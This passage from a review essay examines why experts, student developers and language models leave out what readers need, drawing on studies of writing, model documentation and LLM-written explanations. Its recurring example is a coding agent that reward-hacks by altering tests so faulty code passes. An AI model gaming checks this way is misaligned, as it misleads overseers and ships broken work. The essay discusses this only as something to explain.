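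*The Role of Readers in Writing Development* (Rijlaarsdam, Braaksma and colleagues, 2009) summarises Traxler and Gernsbacher's experiments, in which writers described figures for readers to pick out. Revising the descriptions helped readers only if the writers had received feedback. The writers with feedback also wrote better descriptions of new figures. In later experiments, half of the writers did the readers' task themselves, picking out figures from other people's descriptions. These writers also revised successfully, while writers who did an unrelated task did not.

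Holliway (2002), in *Perspective-taking in Young Writer’s Descriptive Writing*, repeated the idea with 154 school pupils in the fifth and ninth grades. Each pupil described three tangrams, which are figures made of triangles and other simple shapes. A week later, every pupil learned which descriptions had worked and revised them. Before revising, some also rated another pupil's descriptions, and others used another pupil's descriptions to pick out figures, as a reader would. In the third week, everyone described three new figures. Averaged over both grades, readers identified this many figures out of three:

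| What the writers did before revising | First version | Revised version | New figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received feedback only | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Received feedback and rated descriptions | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Received feedback and did the reader's task | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

Only the pupils who did the reader's task improved significantly. But Holliway assigned pupils to groups after they had written their first descriptions, so that group started low by chance, and some of its later improvement was probably a return to its normal level. On the new figures, the group did only slightly better than the pupils who had rated descriptions.

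Pupils who received only feedback did no better than at the start when they had new figures to describe. Similarly, learning how one listener took a sarcastic voicemail did not help students judge the next one. Traxler and Gernsbacher's students did better, perhaps because they were older, or because geometric figures are similar enough for a method that works for one to work for the next.

Lessons from feedback carry over less well in some other tasks. In *Are you thinking what I'm thinking?*, Nedergaard and Smith (2024) had pairs play a game in which one player gives a one-word clue and the other guesses the target. For "heart", the clue "love" comes to mind first, but "cardiovascular" is much more likely to work. In the first experiment, players found out after each turn whether the clue had worked, but they did not appear to get better at taking their partner's perspective. A failed clue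 doesn't show what the partner was thinking, so players may have had little to learn from.

More detailed feedback may work better. Rijlaarsdam and colleagues describe studies in which Karen Schriver gave college students transcripts of readers thinking aloud as they struggled with a text. After practising with these, the students were better at spotting where omissions would cause problems, which is close to the skill the engineers lack. The improvement extended to texts that no reader had yet commented on.

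Reminding writers about their readers helps less. In experiments by Sato and Matsushima, also reviewed by Rijlaarsdam and colleagues, writers spent longer planning and produced longer, more complex descriptions of figures when their instructions stressed what readers would need. But just telling ninth-graders to keep the audience in mind did not improve their texts, while comments and drawings from actual readers did.

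### Explanation as a search

An honest explainer can give a bad explanation without misjudging the reader. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, model explanation as a search through what the explainer knows. Concepts are points in a network, and lines connect related ones. To explain something new, the explainer has to find a concept the other person already has and build a path from it to the new one.

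An explanation for the manager could well start with a salesperson who books fake orders to reach a bonus target. The manager surely knows of such cases, and they are a fair comparison for an agent that alters a test to make faulty code pass. The engineers probably know of them too, but may not think of them when explaining the agent's behaviour.

In the simplest version of the model, every concept connects to every other, and the explainer tries them one at a time without knowing which are shared. The average number of attempts needed is:

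> E(T) = N / (K + 1)

- N is the number of concepts the explainer knows, including the one to be explained.
- K is the number of concepts that both people know and that could serve as a starting point.

Someone who knows 300 concepts and shares 9 of them with the listener will need 30 attempts on average to find a shared one. With 29 shared concepts, the average falls to 10.

Each attempt takes time, and the explainer does not know how much the two people share. If every possible amount is equally likely, the first attempt has a one-in-two chance of success. If it fails, the explainer has reason to think they share less than expected, and the chance for the second attempt falls to about one in three. If the time for each attempt is worth 40% as much as a successful explanation, it makes sense to give up after one failure. The explanation has then failed even though both people were honest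 and motivated and the next concept might have worked.

Truong and colleagues also conclude that people who know more may have less reason to start explaining. Suppose two explainers each share ten concepts with the listener. If one has 100 concepts to choose from and the other has 1,000, their first attempts have a 10% and a 1% chance of success, respectively.

That result depends on the explainer choosing blindly. Real engineers have some idea of what managers know, and would try sales bonuses well before gradient descent. The model shows that shared knowledge can exist and go unused, but it contains no data on how often this happens or how large the experts' disadvantage is.

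The curse of knowledge is a different failure. In the model, the explainer finds out after each attempt whether the listener knows the concept, but a person writing a memo doesn't. An engineer who wrongly believes that the manager knows what a grader is will stop searching immediately, convinced that the explanation is complete, whereas one who has run out of time or ideas will know that it isn't. Asking writers how well they expect to be understood could therefore help to separate the two failures.

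### Five kinds of omission

The engineers' sentence has five kinds of omission: terms, steps, comparison figures, limits and consequences. They differ in how easily a reader can spot them and in what would prevent them. The right-hand column below shows, with invented facts, how the engineers could have filled each gap.

| Kind | What the sentence lacks | What the engineers could add |
|---|---|---|
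| Term | The meaning of "reward hacking" and the other jargon | "Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the job." |
| Step | How a loose grader led to more reward hacking | "The grader only checked whether the tests passed. The agent got full marks for altering tests, so training made it do this more often." |
| Comparison figure | What the 8% is a share of, and what the rate was before | "It did this in 40 of 500 tasks, up from 15 before the training." |
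| Limit | What the engineers have not established | "We only tested coding tasks, so we don't know how it behaves on others." |
| Consequence | What this means for the release | "Customers could receive faulty code that appears to pass its tests. A fix would take three weeks." |

The experiments so far mainly provide evidence about terms and steps. The wiring experts left out steps, and the misinformed computer experts used too many unexplained terms. Nobody in these studies counted missing limits or comparison figures. However, some laypeople in the study by Wittwer and colleagues asked for the other kinds of information, such as how fast an FTP transfer is or what happens if you leave Active X switched on.

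Readers can easily notice an unfamiliar word, and a manager with a decision to make will probably notice that the sentence doesn't mention what could happen to customers. It is much harder to notice that the sentence leaves out a limit on the result. "Rose to 8%" doesn't indicate that the engineers tested only coding tasks, and a manager who doesn't suspect this has no reason to ask.

A template would help most with omissions that readers tend to miss. A box labelled "What we did not test" makes the engineers write something about limits, even if they assume the manager already knows them. But they will fill in the box in their own vocabulary, so a template won't do much about unexplained terms. A question from the manager works better for those.

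Some of these kinds are better evidence of the curse of knowledge than others. Engineers gain little by leaving "grader" undefined, so an honest misjudgement is a plausible cause. But Warren and colleagues cite research showing that scholars use technical language to appear competent, although the marketing academics in their own study thought the writers of the least clear articles were less competent. A missing limit or consequence is more suspicious, because including it could delay the release. The engineers may have assumed that the manager knew they had tested only coding tasks, or they may have preferred not to mention it. One way to find out would be to ask them, before the manager reads the report, whether they think the manager knows which tasks they tested.

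## Explanations written by developers

The third premise is that the people and models that explain AI systems also misjudge their readers and leave things out. The most detailed evidence on human developers comes from Abba Omar and colleagues, who had 124 graduate students explain an AI system used to screen patients. The explanations were mostly poor, but the reason is less clear.

### The eye-screening assignment

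The students were taking a course in software engineering and machine learning. Across the whole course, 63% of students had worked on data science in a job, an internship or a research project, and 51% had similar experience in software engineering.

The students' homework was to explain a cheap screening device for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina from uncontrolled diabetes. A nurse or volunteer would photograph the patient's eye with a smartphone and a special lens, and a model would grade the damage from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). The device was hypothetical, but the students had a working model and real retina images. They had to write a global explanation of how the model works in general, which might help a nurse, and an individual explanation of one result, which might help the patient.

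Each student received one of six policies at random, three short and three long. At each length, one policy gave no purpose for the explanations, one gave the purpose of helping people and AI work together, and one gave the purpose of preserving people's dignity. All six required explanations to be accessible to the reader. The long ones added more specific requirements, such as describing the model's limitations and keeping texts for untrained users at an eighth-grade reading level (age 13 to 14). The researchers expected the long policies to produce better explanations.

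Whatever the policy, students mostly handed in what their software tools produced. Of the individual explanations, 98% included a visual element, typically the retina image with the regions that had influenced the model marked on it. Accuracy figures appeared in 82% of the students' work. The researchers judged only 2% of the explanations to be clear and accessible to end users.

Students whose policy required an eighth-grade reading level did no better on accessibility than the others (p = 0.97). Too few explanations in either group were accessible for the comparison to detect a small benefit, but it does rule out a large one. If the requirement had worked for even one in five of the 57 students who received it, there would have been about 11 accessible explanations, several times as many as the researchers found in the whole experiment.

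The students also had to give evidence that they had met the policy. Thirty-one claimed to have evidence that their explanations were accessible, and the researchers agreed with two of them.

### A bad explanation and a good one

One student used SHAP, which scores each input's influence on a prediction, to explain a prediction made from a photograph of a patient's eye. The inputs were pixels, so every pixel got a score, and the student printed the scores for the top row as a long list. Even an expert could not have learned anything about the eye from that list.

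Such extreme cases were uncommon. More often, the explanation would have made sense to a fellow student. More than half of the global explanations included Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement between two sets of ratings, corrected for chance) or similar technical material, such as confusion matrices (tables of predicted grades against true ones). Almost half of the individual explanations highlighted parts of the retina without explaining to the patient what those parts meant. Only a few covered what the result meant for the patient or what to do next.

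A successful explanation gave the patient's details and the diagnosis, proliferative diabetic retinopathy. It described this as a serious condition in which abnormal new blood vessels grow in the retina and can lead to blindness, and it included advice to see an eye specialist urgently.

Medical professionals who spoke to the researchers preferred explanations even shorter than the students' best ones. They would have left out the annotated image and kept only the result, the next step, a contact for questions and, because the policy required it, the personal data used. Most patients were missing a few sentences about their own situation, which would have fitted easily into the space students used to explain the model.

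### When the policy counted towards the grade

In the first experiment, students' grades did not depend on following the policy, so they may not have tried to follow it. A later version of the paper adds a second experiment that addresses this. The researchers gave another 70 students the same long policy, told them which readers to write for, and graded them on compliance.

Compliance with most of the requirements improved. The global explanations, in particular, focused more on how nurses would use the device. But the language barely changed. The researchers judged that 88% of the individual explanations in the first experiment and 86% in the second required machine learning expertise. Only 20% of the students in the second experiment reported which personal data the system had used, and 47% explained how to report misuse or harm. Some students encouraged users to report problems but gave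 no contact details.

Only four individual explanations passed the eighth-grade test, which the researchers carried out with the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

> Grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The formula can show that a text is hard to read, but a good score doesn't mean that readers will understand it. For example, the sentence "The loss on the test set fell" has seven words of one syllable each, so its grade is 2.73 + 11.8 − 15.59, or about −1, which is below first-grade level. But a patient wouldn't know that "loss" measures a model's errors, or that the "test set" is data kept back from training.

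### Was it the curse of knowledge?

Abba Omar and colleagues partly blame a failure of imagination. That is plausible, but the students' own comments only partly fit the curse of knowledge.

Someone who overestimates what patients know would presumably think their explanation is clear. The 29 students whose claims of accessibility the researchers rejected may have thought so, but they may also have just been completing a required part of the homework. Almost every student, however, reported trouble writing in plain language, and many admitted they did not know how to meet the requirement. These students knew their texts were too technical but had trouble fixing them.

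Hardly any of them mentioned how difficult it is to know what a patient or nurse would want explained. The curse of knowledge is therefore more likely to explain the missing consequences and next steps than to explain the jargon, though those omissions could also have several other causes.

The most obvious explanation is that the students knew too little. They had no medical training and, unlike developers at a medical company, they had nobody to ask how clinicians talk to patients. A student who doesn't know what happens after a bad screening result can't tell the patient, however well they imagine the patient's position. This is nearly the reverse of the curse of knowledge, since the writer lacks information that the reader needs.

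About a fifth of the individual explanations used medical terms such as "microaneurysms" without defining them. The writers were engineers, so long familiarity with the terms can't be the reason. They may have copied the terms from medical sources. But the curse of knowledge is still a possible cause, because after a few minutes of learning, the students in Tullis and Feder's experiments overestimated what others knew.

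The course is another possible cause. It had introduced the students to tools for explaining models, and students who have just learned to use a tool will want to show in their homework that they can use it. Their reader was also a grader who knew machine learning. Students who wrote for the grader would have judged their reader correctly, and a marked-up image with a confusion matrix might have been a complete explanation for that reader.

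The second experiment makes this less likely to be the full explanation, since the jargon persisted when students could gain marks by removing it. But the experiment doesn't rule this out, because the students came from a different semester and the researchers changed two things at once by naming the readers and enforcing the policy.

Students may also have lacked the skill or motivation to write better. Few engineering degrees teach writing, and one student argued that engineers should spend their time on systems, not documentation. A student with that view might know what patients don't understand and still not consider explaining it part of the job.

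The experiment cannot separate these causes. All the students knew about machine learning, so there was no group of less informed writers to compare them with. Nobody asked the students how much they thought a patient would understand, so we cannot calculate w, the bias index. Other designs can solve both problems by varying what writers know and recording how much they expect readers to understand.

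No patients or nurses read the explanations either. The researchers judged them on the basis of interviews with doctors, patients and regulators. Two raters who coded the same 40 explanations agreed almost perfectly, which shows only that they applied their criteria consistently. Abba Omar and colleagues warn that they may have been stricter than ordinary users would be. They could equally have been too lenient, since they know a lot about machine learning and retinopathy, and the curse of knowledge would lead them to overestimate what a patient can follow.

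### Developers as their own test readers

A developer with no patient available will probably check an explanation by reading it or asking a colleague to. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) studied how much such a reading differs from a layperson's. They compared 96 students from a university AI course with 83 online workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Both groups were adults aged 25 or under with similar levels of education.

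Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and relied on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots that made exactly the same moves, sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing. The only difference was how the robots commented on what they were doing:

- The reasoning robot explained in everyday language why it was making each move.
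- The announcing robot only stated the move, for example "I will move right".
- The numbers robot displayed a row of figures without labels.

The figures were Q-values, which estimate how much future reward each possible action will bring. Someone who knew this could tell which move the robot rated most highly, but not why. Participants ranked the robots by how understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed, how much confidence they inspired, and how much they deserved another chance after failing.

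The reasoning robot did best overall in both groups, but the groups disagreed about the other two. The AI students' odds of ranking the numbers robot higher were about twice those of the online workers across all five questions, and nearly nine times as high on understandability. The online workers' odds of ranking the announcing robot higher on understandability were about three times those of the AI students.

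The AI students, too, found the announcing robot easier to understand than the numbers robot, and only a small minority of them worked out what the figures were. But they considered the numbers robot more intelligent, and many believed they could use the figures to find faults, either immediately or after studying them. Ehsan and colleagues call this an unwarranted faith in numbers.

If developers in general read explanations this way, technical output will seem more useful to them when they check their own work than it is to others. The eye-screening students could have seen something in their highlighted pixels that might help with debugging and concluded that the image explained the result. They might never have considered what patients know.

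The online workers' comments also suggest that developers can't rely on lay readers to point out what an explanation is missing. Some took the figures as a sign of superior intelligence because they could not understand them. Others found the announcing robot reassuring because its words matched its movements, although it never gave a reason for anything.

These findings all concern impressions. Ehsan and colleagues did not test whether anyone understood the robots or could predict what they would do next, and they did not ask the AI students to guess how laypeople would rank the robots. The two groups may also have differed in ways other than their knowledge of AI, since one was made up of students at a single university and the other of people who do paid tasks online.

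Ehsan and colleagues also cite an earlier workplace study in which business analysts took an accuracy score as a verdict on whether the system was good or bad, while data scientists looking at the same score thought about which kinds of error lay behind it. This difference matters for the eye-screening explanations because most of them reported accuracy. If 10 out of 100 patients have the disease, a model that declares all 100 healthy is 90% accurate but misses every case. A data scientist would know to check for this, but a nurse might take 90% as a good mark. The better global explanations in the experiment gave nurses the rates of missed cases and false alarms instead.

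### Model cards and similar documents

Students' homework may not represent what companies publish. Developers release model cards, which describe a model's uses, performance and limits, and system cards, which are longer. They and others also write impact assessments and incident reports. Some of these documents reach board members, officials and journalists, so it would be useful to know how well those readers understand them.

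No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this for system cards, model cards or AI incident reports. Researchers have instead measured which documents people prefer, how difficult the language is, or what people can do with a document in front of them.

Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) come closest to a test in *Impact Assessment Card*. They wrote two kinds of document about two supermarket systems, one for recognising customers' faces at the checkout and one for reading licence plates in the car park. The first kind was a conventional impact assessment report, and the second was a card that used short phrases and charts to cover the same topics in less detail.

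The 235 participants each used the report for one system and the card for the other. After reading, they wrote an email that supported or opposed the system. Developers and compliance experts addressed theirs to an ethics committee, and members of the public wrote to the company that had installed the system. Two of the researchers, who did not know which document the writer had used, scored each email from 1 to 5. A high score required a clear position and varied arguments specific to the system.

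| Who wrote the email | Average score with the report | Average score with the card | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 1.36 |
| 65 compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 1.28 |
| 105 members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 1.01 |

Both the public and the developers did badly with the report, probably in large part because of its length and layout. Some members of the public complained about jargon and irrelevant details, such as the training datasets, which could be a result of the curse of knowledge. But if the report's main fault were that it assumed too much technical knowledge, the developers should have coped with it, and the card should have helped the public most. The developers' emails were nearly as poor as the public's, and the card helped the developers slightly more, although the gains are not strictly comparable because the tasks differed a little between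 the groups.

The scores also don't measure comprehension directly. The card listed risks in short phrases, and participants could copy a phrase into an email without understanding it. Others may have understood the report well and written a lazy email. Some participants, including developers, felt the card was too simple and might have left out something important. A question about the content could have settled whether it had.

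Other studies report readers' opinions, which are further from a test of understanding. Bogucka and colleagues cite research by Bracamonte and colleagues in which non-experts rated long versions of a model card less understandable than a short one. But readers may think they understand a short card because it doesn't mention the difficult parts. *RiskRAG* (2025) similarly reports which of two risk reports developers and other professionals preferred, and why.

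*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports interviews about labels for AI models. One interviewee doubted that anyone without knowledge of machine learning would really understand the labels, and the interviewees disagreed about whom the labels were for. Such doubts are worth hearing, but if the interviewees know the field themselves, the curse of knowledge may distort their judgement of what others will understand.

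*The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026) covers documents explicitly meant for the public. The median Flesch-Kincaid grade of 101 statements was 14.16, almost the same as for privacy policies. That grade corresponds to the second or third year of university, so many citizens would struggle to read the statements.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence on omissions in published documents. The team interviewed 12 technical and policy specialists about what they needed from reports of AI test results, and built a tool that presents such results differently to researchers and to other readers. The team has not tested whether those other readers understand the version made for them.

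They also examined about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the report omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as how the testers had prompted the model. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and test, only one organisation had reported a result, so readers usually had no other result to check it against. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in about half the cases.

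A board member would hardly notice if the prompt settings were missing, but might well want to know that another laboratory got a different score. The curse of knowledge does not convincingly explain these gaps. When developers and outside testers both reported on the same thing, the outsiders filled in 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers filled in none. Developers know that other engineers can't guess these settings, so they must have left them out for some other reason, such as haste, habit or a wish to avoid scrutiny.

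## Explanations generated by language models

The third premise also applies to language models that write explanations. A model explaining the grader to the manager might leave the same gaps the engineers did, though perhaps only because it imitates expert writing.

### What the bias would mean for a model

The bias index measures guesses about less informed people. Models can produce such guesses, so the index applies to them regardless of how they work internally. A model has the curse of knowledge if its estimates of what readers know, or the texts it writes for them, are biased towards the information available to it, whether from training or from its input, such as the log of an agent's actions.

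There is some reason to expect language models to overestimate what their readers know. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, point out that models like Llama 3 learn from as many as 15 trillion words, while a typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million by the age of 12. Recent models are better than people at predicting the next word of a text, which makes them worse at predicting where human readers will slow down. For example, they predict names such as Tupelo, Elvis Presley's birthplace, much more easily than people do. A model that treated everything it could easily predict as common knowledge would overestimate its readers. But its training text also includes questions from beginners, which could teach it what people don't know.

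Writing a good explanation for the manager takes at least three abilities:

- **Stating what the reader knows.** If someone asks whether a manager without AI training knows what "RL" stands for, the model answers no.
- **Acting on it while writing.** The model defines "RL" or avoids the term.
- **Noticing what a text lacks.** Given the engineers' finished sentence, the model points out that the 8% has no baseline.

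A model can have one of these abilities without the others. The same may be true of people, such as the wiring experts who told novices to "close the circuit".

### Characters who know too much

The best evidence that models can state another person's limits without taking them into account comes from role-play. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) had models speak as characters in 480 short scenes. In one scene, two mechanics speak Spanish to each other about where they have hidden a mirror, which is in the warehouse. The character hears them but doesn't know the language, and a companion asks what they said. The model playing the character is given the Spanish sentence, which it understands, and a list of the languages the character speaks. It should answer that the character doesn't know.

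If the character mentions a warehouse anyway, that could be a lucky guess. Zhang therefore gave every scene a twin that differs only in the hidden fact, so that the mechanics might be discussing an envelope in the parking lot instead. A program then checks each reply for the object or place from its own scene, and for the object or place from the twin:

> Net use = share of replies that name the scene's own fact − share that name the twin's fact

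A blind guess is as likely to match the twin's fact as the scene's own, so subtracting the twin's rate cancels out the guesses. In an invented example, if 75% of replies named the scene's own fact and 5% named the twin's, net use would be 70 percentage points.

Zhang ran all the scenes on 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their net use was 67 points for speech in a language the character did not know and 72 points for speech the character could not hear. Every model scored above 45 points in both cases.

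Most of these models could state the character's limits correctly. Zhang asked them separately, out of character, whether the character could hear and understand the speech. Ten of the 11 were right in at least 87% of the scenes with a foreign language. In the scenes they got right, net use was still 68 points. One character said it couldn't understand the speech, then mentioned what was said in the same reply: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

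Stating the limit explicitly helped some models more than others. When Zhang added a sentence saying the character did not speak the language, net use fell by 33 points on average but remained between 39 and 69 points for six of the models.

Five of the six proprietary models rarely used what the character could not know, at least in the main test. Their net use in percentage points was:

| Model | Unknown language | Speech out of earshot | Out of earshot, before and after a change of format |
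|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 0.5 → 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 0.0 → 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

These models passed on the speech at least 99% of the time when the character could understand it, so they were not simply refusing to talk. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception among the six, but its net use for unknown languages fell from 26 points to 3 when Zhang raised its reasoning effort from low to high.

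For the last column, Zhang changed incidental features of the prompt, such as the layout of the scene record and the description of the character, but not what the character could hear. This made two of the proprietary models noticeably worse. The effect on some open-weight models was much larger: Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 points when only the layout changed. A model that passes this kind of test with one prompt may therefore fail it with another.

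### From leaking to omitting

Zhang's results are only indirect evidence about explanations, because the characters said too much, while the engineers' sentence gives too little information. Both mistakes could come from failing to act on what someone else knows, but a model could make one without the other. For example, a model that repeated everything in its input would fail all of Zhang's scenes but might still write a fairly complete explanation.

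Zhang suggests that the leaks may also have a cause that has little to do with misjudging anyone: models continue a scene the way fiction does, where the author often tells the reader what the characters missed. Consistent with this, the open-weight models leaked nearly as much when they wrote the character's line as the scene's author. A model writing a memo for a manager is imitating a different kind of text, with different conventions.

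Zhang's most reliable remedy was to give the models only what the character could observe, which stopped the leaks. This would not help an explainer either, because a model has to know about the reward hacking to explain it. A remedy that is easier to adapt was to have the open-weight models list what the character could perceive before answering, which reduced net use by 65% on average. A model could similarly list what the manager knows before writing to them. That would work only if the list were right, and two of Zhang's models often included the hidden facts in theirs.

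The most important finding for explanations is that a model's correct statement about what someone knows is weak evidence that it will write accordingly. A company therefore can't check whether a model's explanations suit managers by asking it whether managers know what a grader is.

### Writing for a given reader

More direct evidence comes from experiments in which models had to explain something to a particular kind of reader. In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) had the June 2023 version of GPT-4 answer questions such as "Why is the sky blue?" for adults with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. Raters who did not know the intended level identified it for only 50% of the explanations, when guessing would have given about a third. Raters identified the intended level for 79% of the explanations that the researchers collected from the web for 40 of the questions.

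In a second experiment, adults from each educational group read the explanations. An explanation counted as informative if it introduced a concept new to the reader and connected it to something they already knew. By this measure, GPT-4's explanations were about 20% less informative than those from the web.

Joshi and colleagues curated the web explanations themselves, knowing what the experiment was for, although they describe the curators as lay people. They chose texts that other people had already written for the right audience, such as research papers for graduates and posts from the forum Explain Like I'm Five for readers with an elementary education. GPT-4 also had an advantage, because the second experiment included its explanations only if raters had placed them at the intended level.

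The results don't look much like the curse of knowledge. A writer who overestimates readers should do worst with the least educated, but GPT-4 did worst with graduates. Readers with a physics degree found a suitable explanation informative for only 19% of the questions, probably because most of the explanations told them nothing new. GPT-4 seems to write for someone with a high-school education whatever the instructions, so it does aim too high for readers with less education. Its texts for the elementary group averaged 54 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, roughly the level of the last years of high school. Three smaller models from other developers showed a similar overlap between levels, but Joshi and colleagues checked those only with readability formulas.

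Acharya, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors*, put science and maths questions from Nepal's school curriculum to four somewhat newer models. Evaluators who knew the curriculum judged whether each answer was correct and whether it was clear enough for the pupil's grade:

| Model | Correct solution | Clear explanation |
|---|---|---|
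| GPT-4o | 98.1% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.6% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.5% | 90.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 95.1% | 77.5% |

Acharya and colleagues call this gap the "Expert's Curse" and say that Kimi K2 solved the problem but explained it badly in nearly 22.5% of cases. That figure includes every unclear answer, including any that were also wrong. If all of Kimi K2's wrong answers were also unclear, the share of correct but unclear answers would be about 18%.

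Many answers were still confusing, but the gap between correctness and clarity doesn't by itself show that the models misjudged their readers. A clear answer had to be free of jargon, logically structured and suitable for the grade, which may be harder to achieve than correctness. Human teachers might show the same gap, but Acharya and colleagues did not test any. No pupils read the answers either, so the evaluators had to guess what a ten-year-old would understand, and the curse of knowledge could have misled them.

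### Summaries that readers like and summaries they understand

The best tests with lay readers come from medicine, where journals often publish a plain-language summary next to the scientific abstract. In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) took 50 abstracts with human-written summaries and had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each. Then 150 online workers with no medical training read and rated summaries without knowing who had written them, and answered multiple-choice questions about the studies' motivation, methods and results.

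The readers rated GPT-4's summaries about the same as the human-written ones, and readability formulas scored GPT-4's as easier to read. But the readers answered significantly more questions correctly after reading a human-written summary. The amount they could recall in their own words did not differ significantly.

Omissions may be part of the reason, since readers who felt that a summary had added the background they needed tended to answer more questions correctly. But understanding could also have caused the feeling, because people who understand a text are less likely to feel that something is missing. The data are also noisy. Only about a third of the complete responses passed the researchers' strictest quality checks, and the main comparison includes those that didn't, although careless answers would normally hide a difference rather than create one.

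Other research also suggests that readers' approval is a poor guide to their understanding. In *Accuracy, readability, and understandability of large language models for prostate cancer information*, at least 89% of 514 online workers called each of ChatGPT's simplified texts clear, but only 63% correctly understood one of the texts. Experts' approval has a similar weakness. In *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025), biomedical experts judged the best models' texts about as complete as those written by people, but a text that seems complete to an expert may not be complete for a patient.

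#### Results in the models' favour

In an experiment reported by Neuroscience News, the researcher David Markowitz found that the public understood GPT-4's summaries of scientific papers better than human-written ones. The human summaries, which came from the journal PNAS, may have been easy to improve on. According to *From complexity to clarity*, the paper behind the report, PNAS's lay summaries are barely simpler than its abstracts: about 70% of the words in the summaries are common, compared with 68% in the abstracts.

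The trade article *AI Summaries Clarify Lung Screening Results* describes a 2026 survey of 1,815 US adults in which model-written summaries of scan reports improved comprehension, most of all for people with low literacy. The summaries were apparently compared with the radiologist's own report. The survey therefore shows that a model can improve on a text written for doctors, but not how it compares with a good human explainer.

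GPT-5.2 is the most recent of these models to be compared with expert-written summaries in a comprehension test. *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave 50 lay readers three medical summaries written by experts. For three other abstracts, the readers asked a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and it then wrote a summary based on the conversation. Comprehension scores averaged 9.8 with GPT-5.2 and 9.0 with the expert summaries.

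This result is encouraging, but the readers had learned something from the chatbot's answers before they saw its summary. They also always read the expert-written summaries first, so practice may have helped. And by asking questions, they told the model what they needed, so it did not have to infer this.

Chan and colleagues also measured omissions more directly. Before reading the expert-written summaries, readers had indicated what additional information they needed. Models then wrote summaries of the same abstracts, either without knowing anything about the reader or with a profile based on a survey. The profile did not include the reader's requests. The summaries supplied this much of the requested information:

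| Model | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.0% | 30.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9% | 55.4% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23.8% | 38.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.7% | 38.1% |

GPT-5.2 used the profile much better than GPT-4o did, but it still left out nearly half of what readers had asked for. The measure covers only the models' summaries, so human experts may leave out just as much. Giving GPT-5.2 the profile also lowered the share of its added explanations that the researchers' automated check could confirm from medical literature, from 64% to 51%.

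Noticing what a text lacks is the least tested of the three abilities. One idea is to have a model read the text as a novice would, but *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) reports that models in that role tend to be too coherent.

### Recovering what experts leave out

Models can also help fill in what human experts leave out. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write a guide to how expert tutors respond to mistakes. It worked from 320 conversations in which a primary-school pupil had made a mistake in maths, each with a novice tutor's reply and an expert's. The researchers compared this guide with a three-step guide that earlier research had based on interviews with four expert tutors.

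They then recruited people with no experience of tutoring maths, gave each of them one of several guides or none, and had them reply to five pupils' mistakes. They compared these novices' scores for usefulness and caring, on a scale from 0 to 10, with those of real experts. On average, novices without a guide scored 0.84 points lower than the experts, those with the guide from the interviews scored 0.43 points lower, and those with GPT-4o's guide scored 0.09 points higher.

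The model's advantage came from access to conversations that showed what experts do. When GPT-4o wrote a guide without them, novices did no better with it than with the experts' guide. GPT-4o therefore doesn't seem to be better than experts at judging what novices need to be told, but it can extract steps from experts' behaviour that the experts don't mention in interviews.

GPT-4o's guide improved on the experts' guide mainly in how caring the replies sounded. It included separate steps for acknowledging the pupil's effort and for encouragement, while the experts' guide listed encouragement as one of several options. The replies did not differ significantly in usefulness, and nobody tested whether pupils learned more. GPT-4o also scored the replies, so it might have favoured its own advice, although the results held when other models did the scoring.

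The same method might work for AI systems. A model given many records of engineers investigating reward hacking could perhaps list the checks they make without thinking and explain them to a manager.

### Descriptions of what happens inside a model

The explanations in these experiments were about the sky, school maths and medicine. Models also explain other models, including the patterns of activity inside them that researchers call features. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, describe the usual procedure:

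1. Researchers collect the pieces of text that activate a feature most strongly.
2. A language model reads them and describes what they have in common, for example "legal clauses".
3. Another model sees only this description and predicts how strongly the feature will respond to other texts. The closer the predictions are to the real activity, the better the description scores.

This tests simulatability with a model as the reader, so a description can score well even if no human understands it. Many still score poorly. In an early project on individual neurons, only about 1,000 of 307,200 descriptions scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

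Some omissions result from the instructions. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses a prompt that calls for one short sentence with "no hedging". A model that follows this prompt has no room to add that its description fits only some of the examples. The reader then misses an important limit, even though the model has not misjudged what the reader knows.

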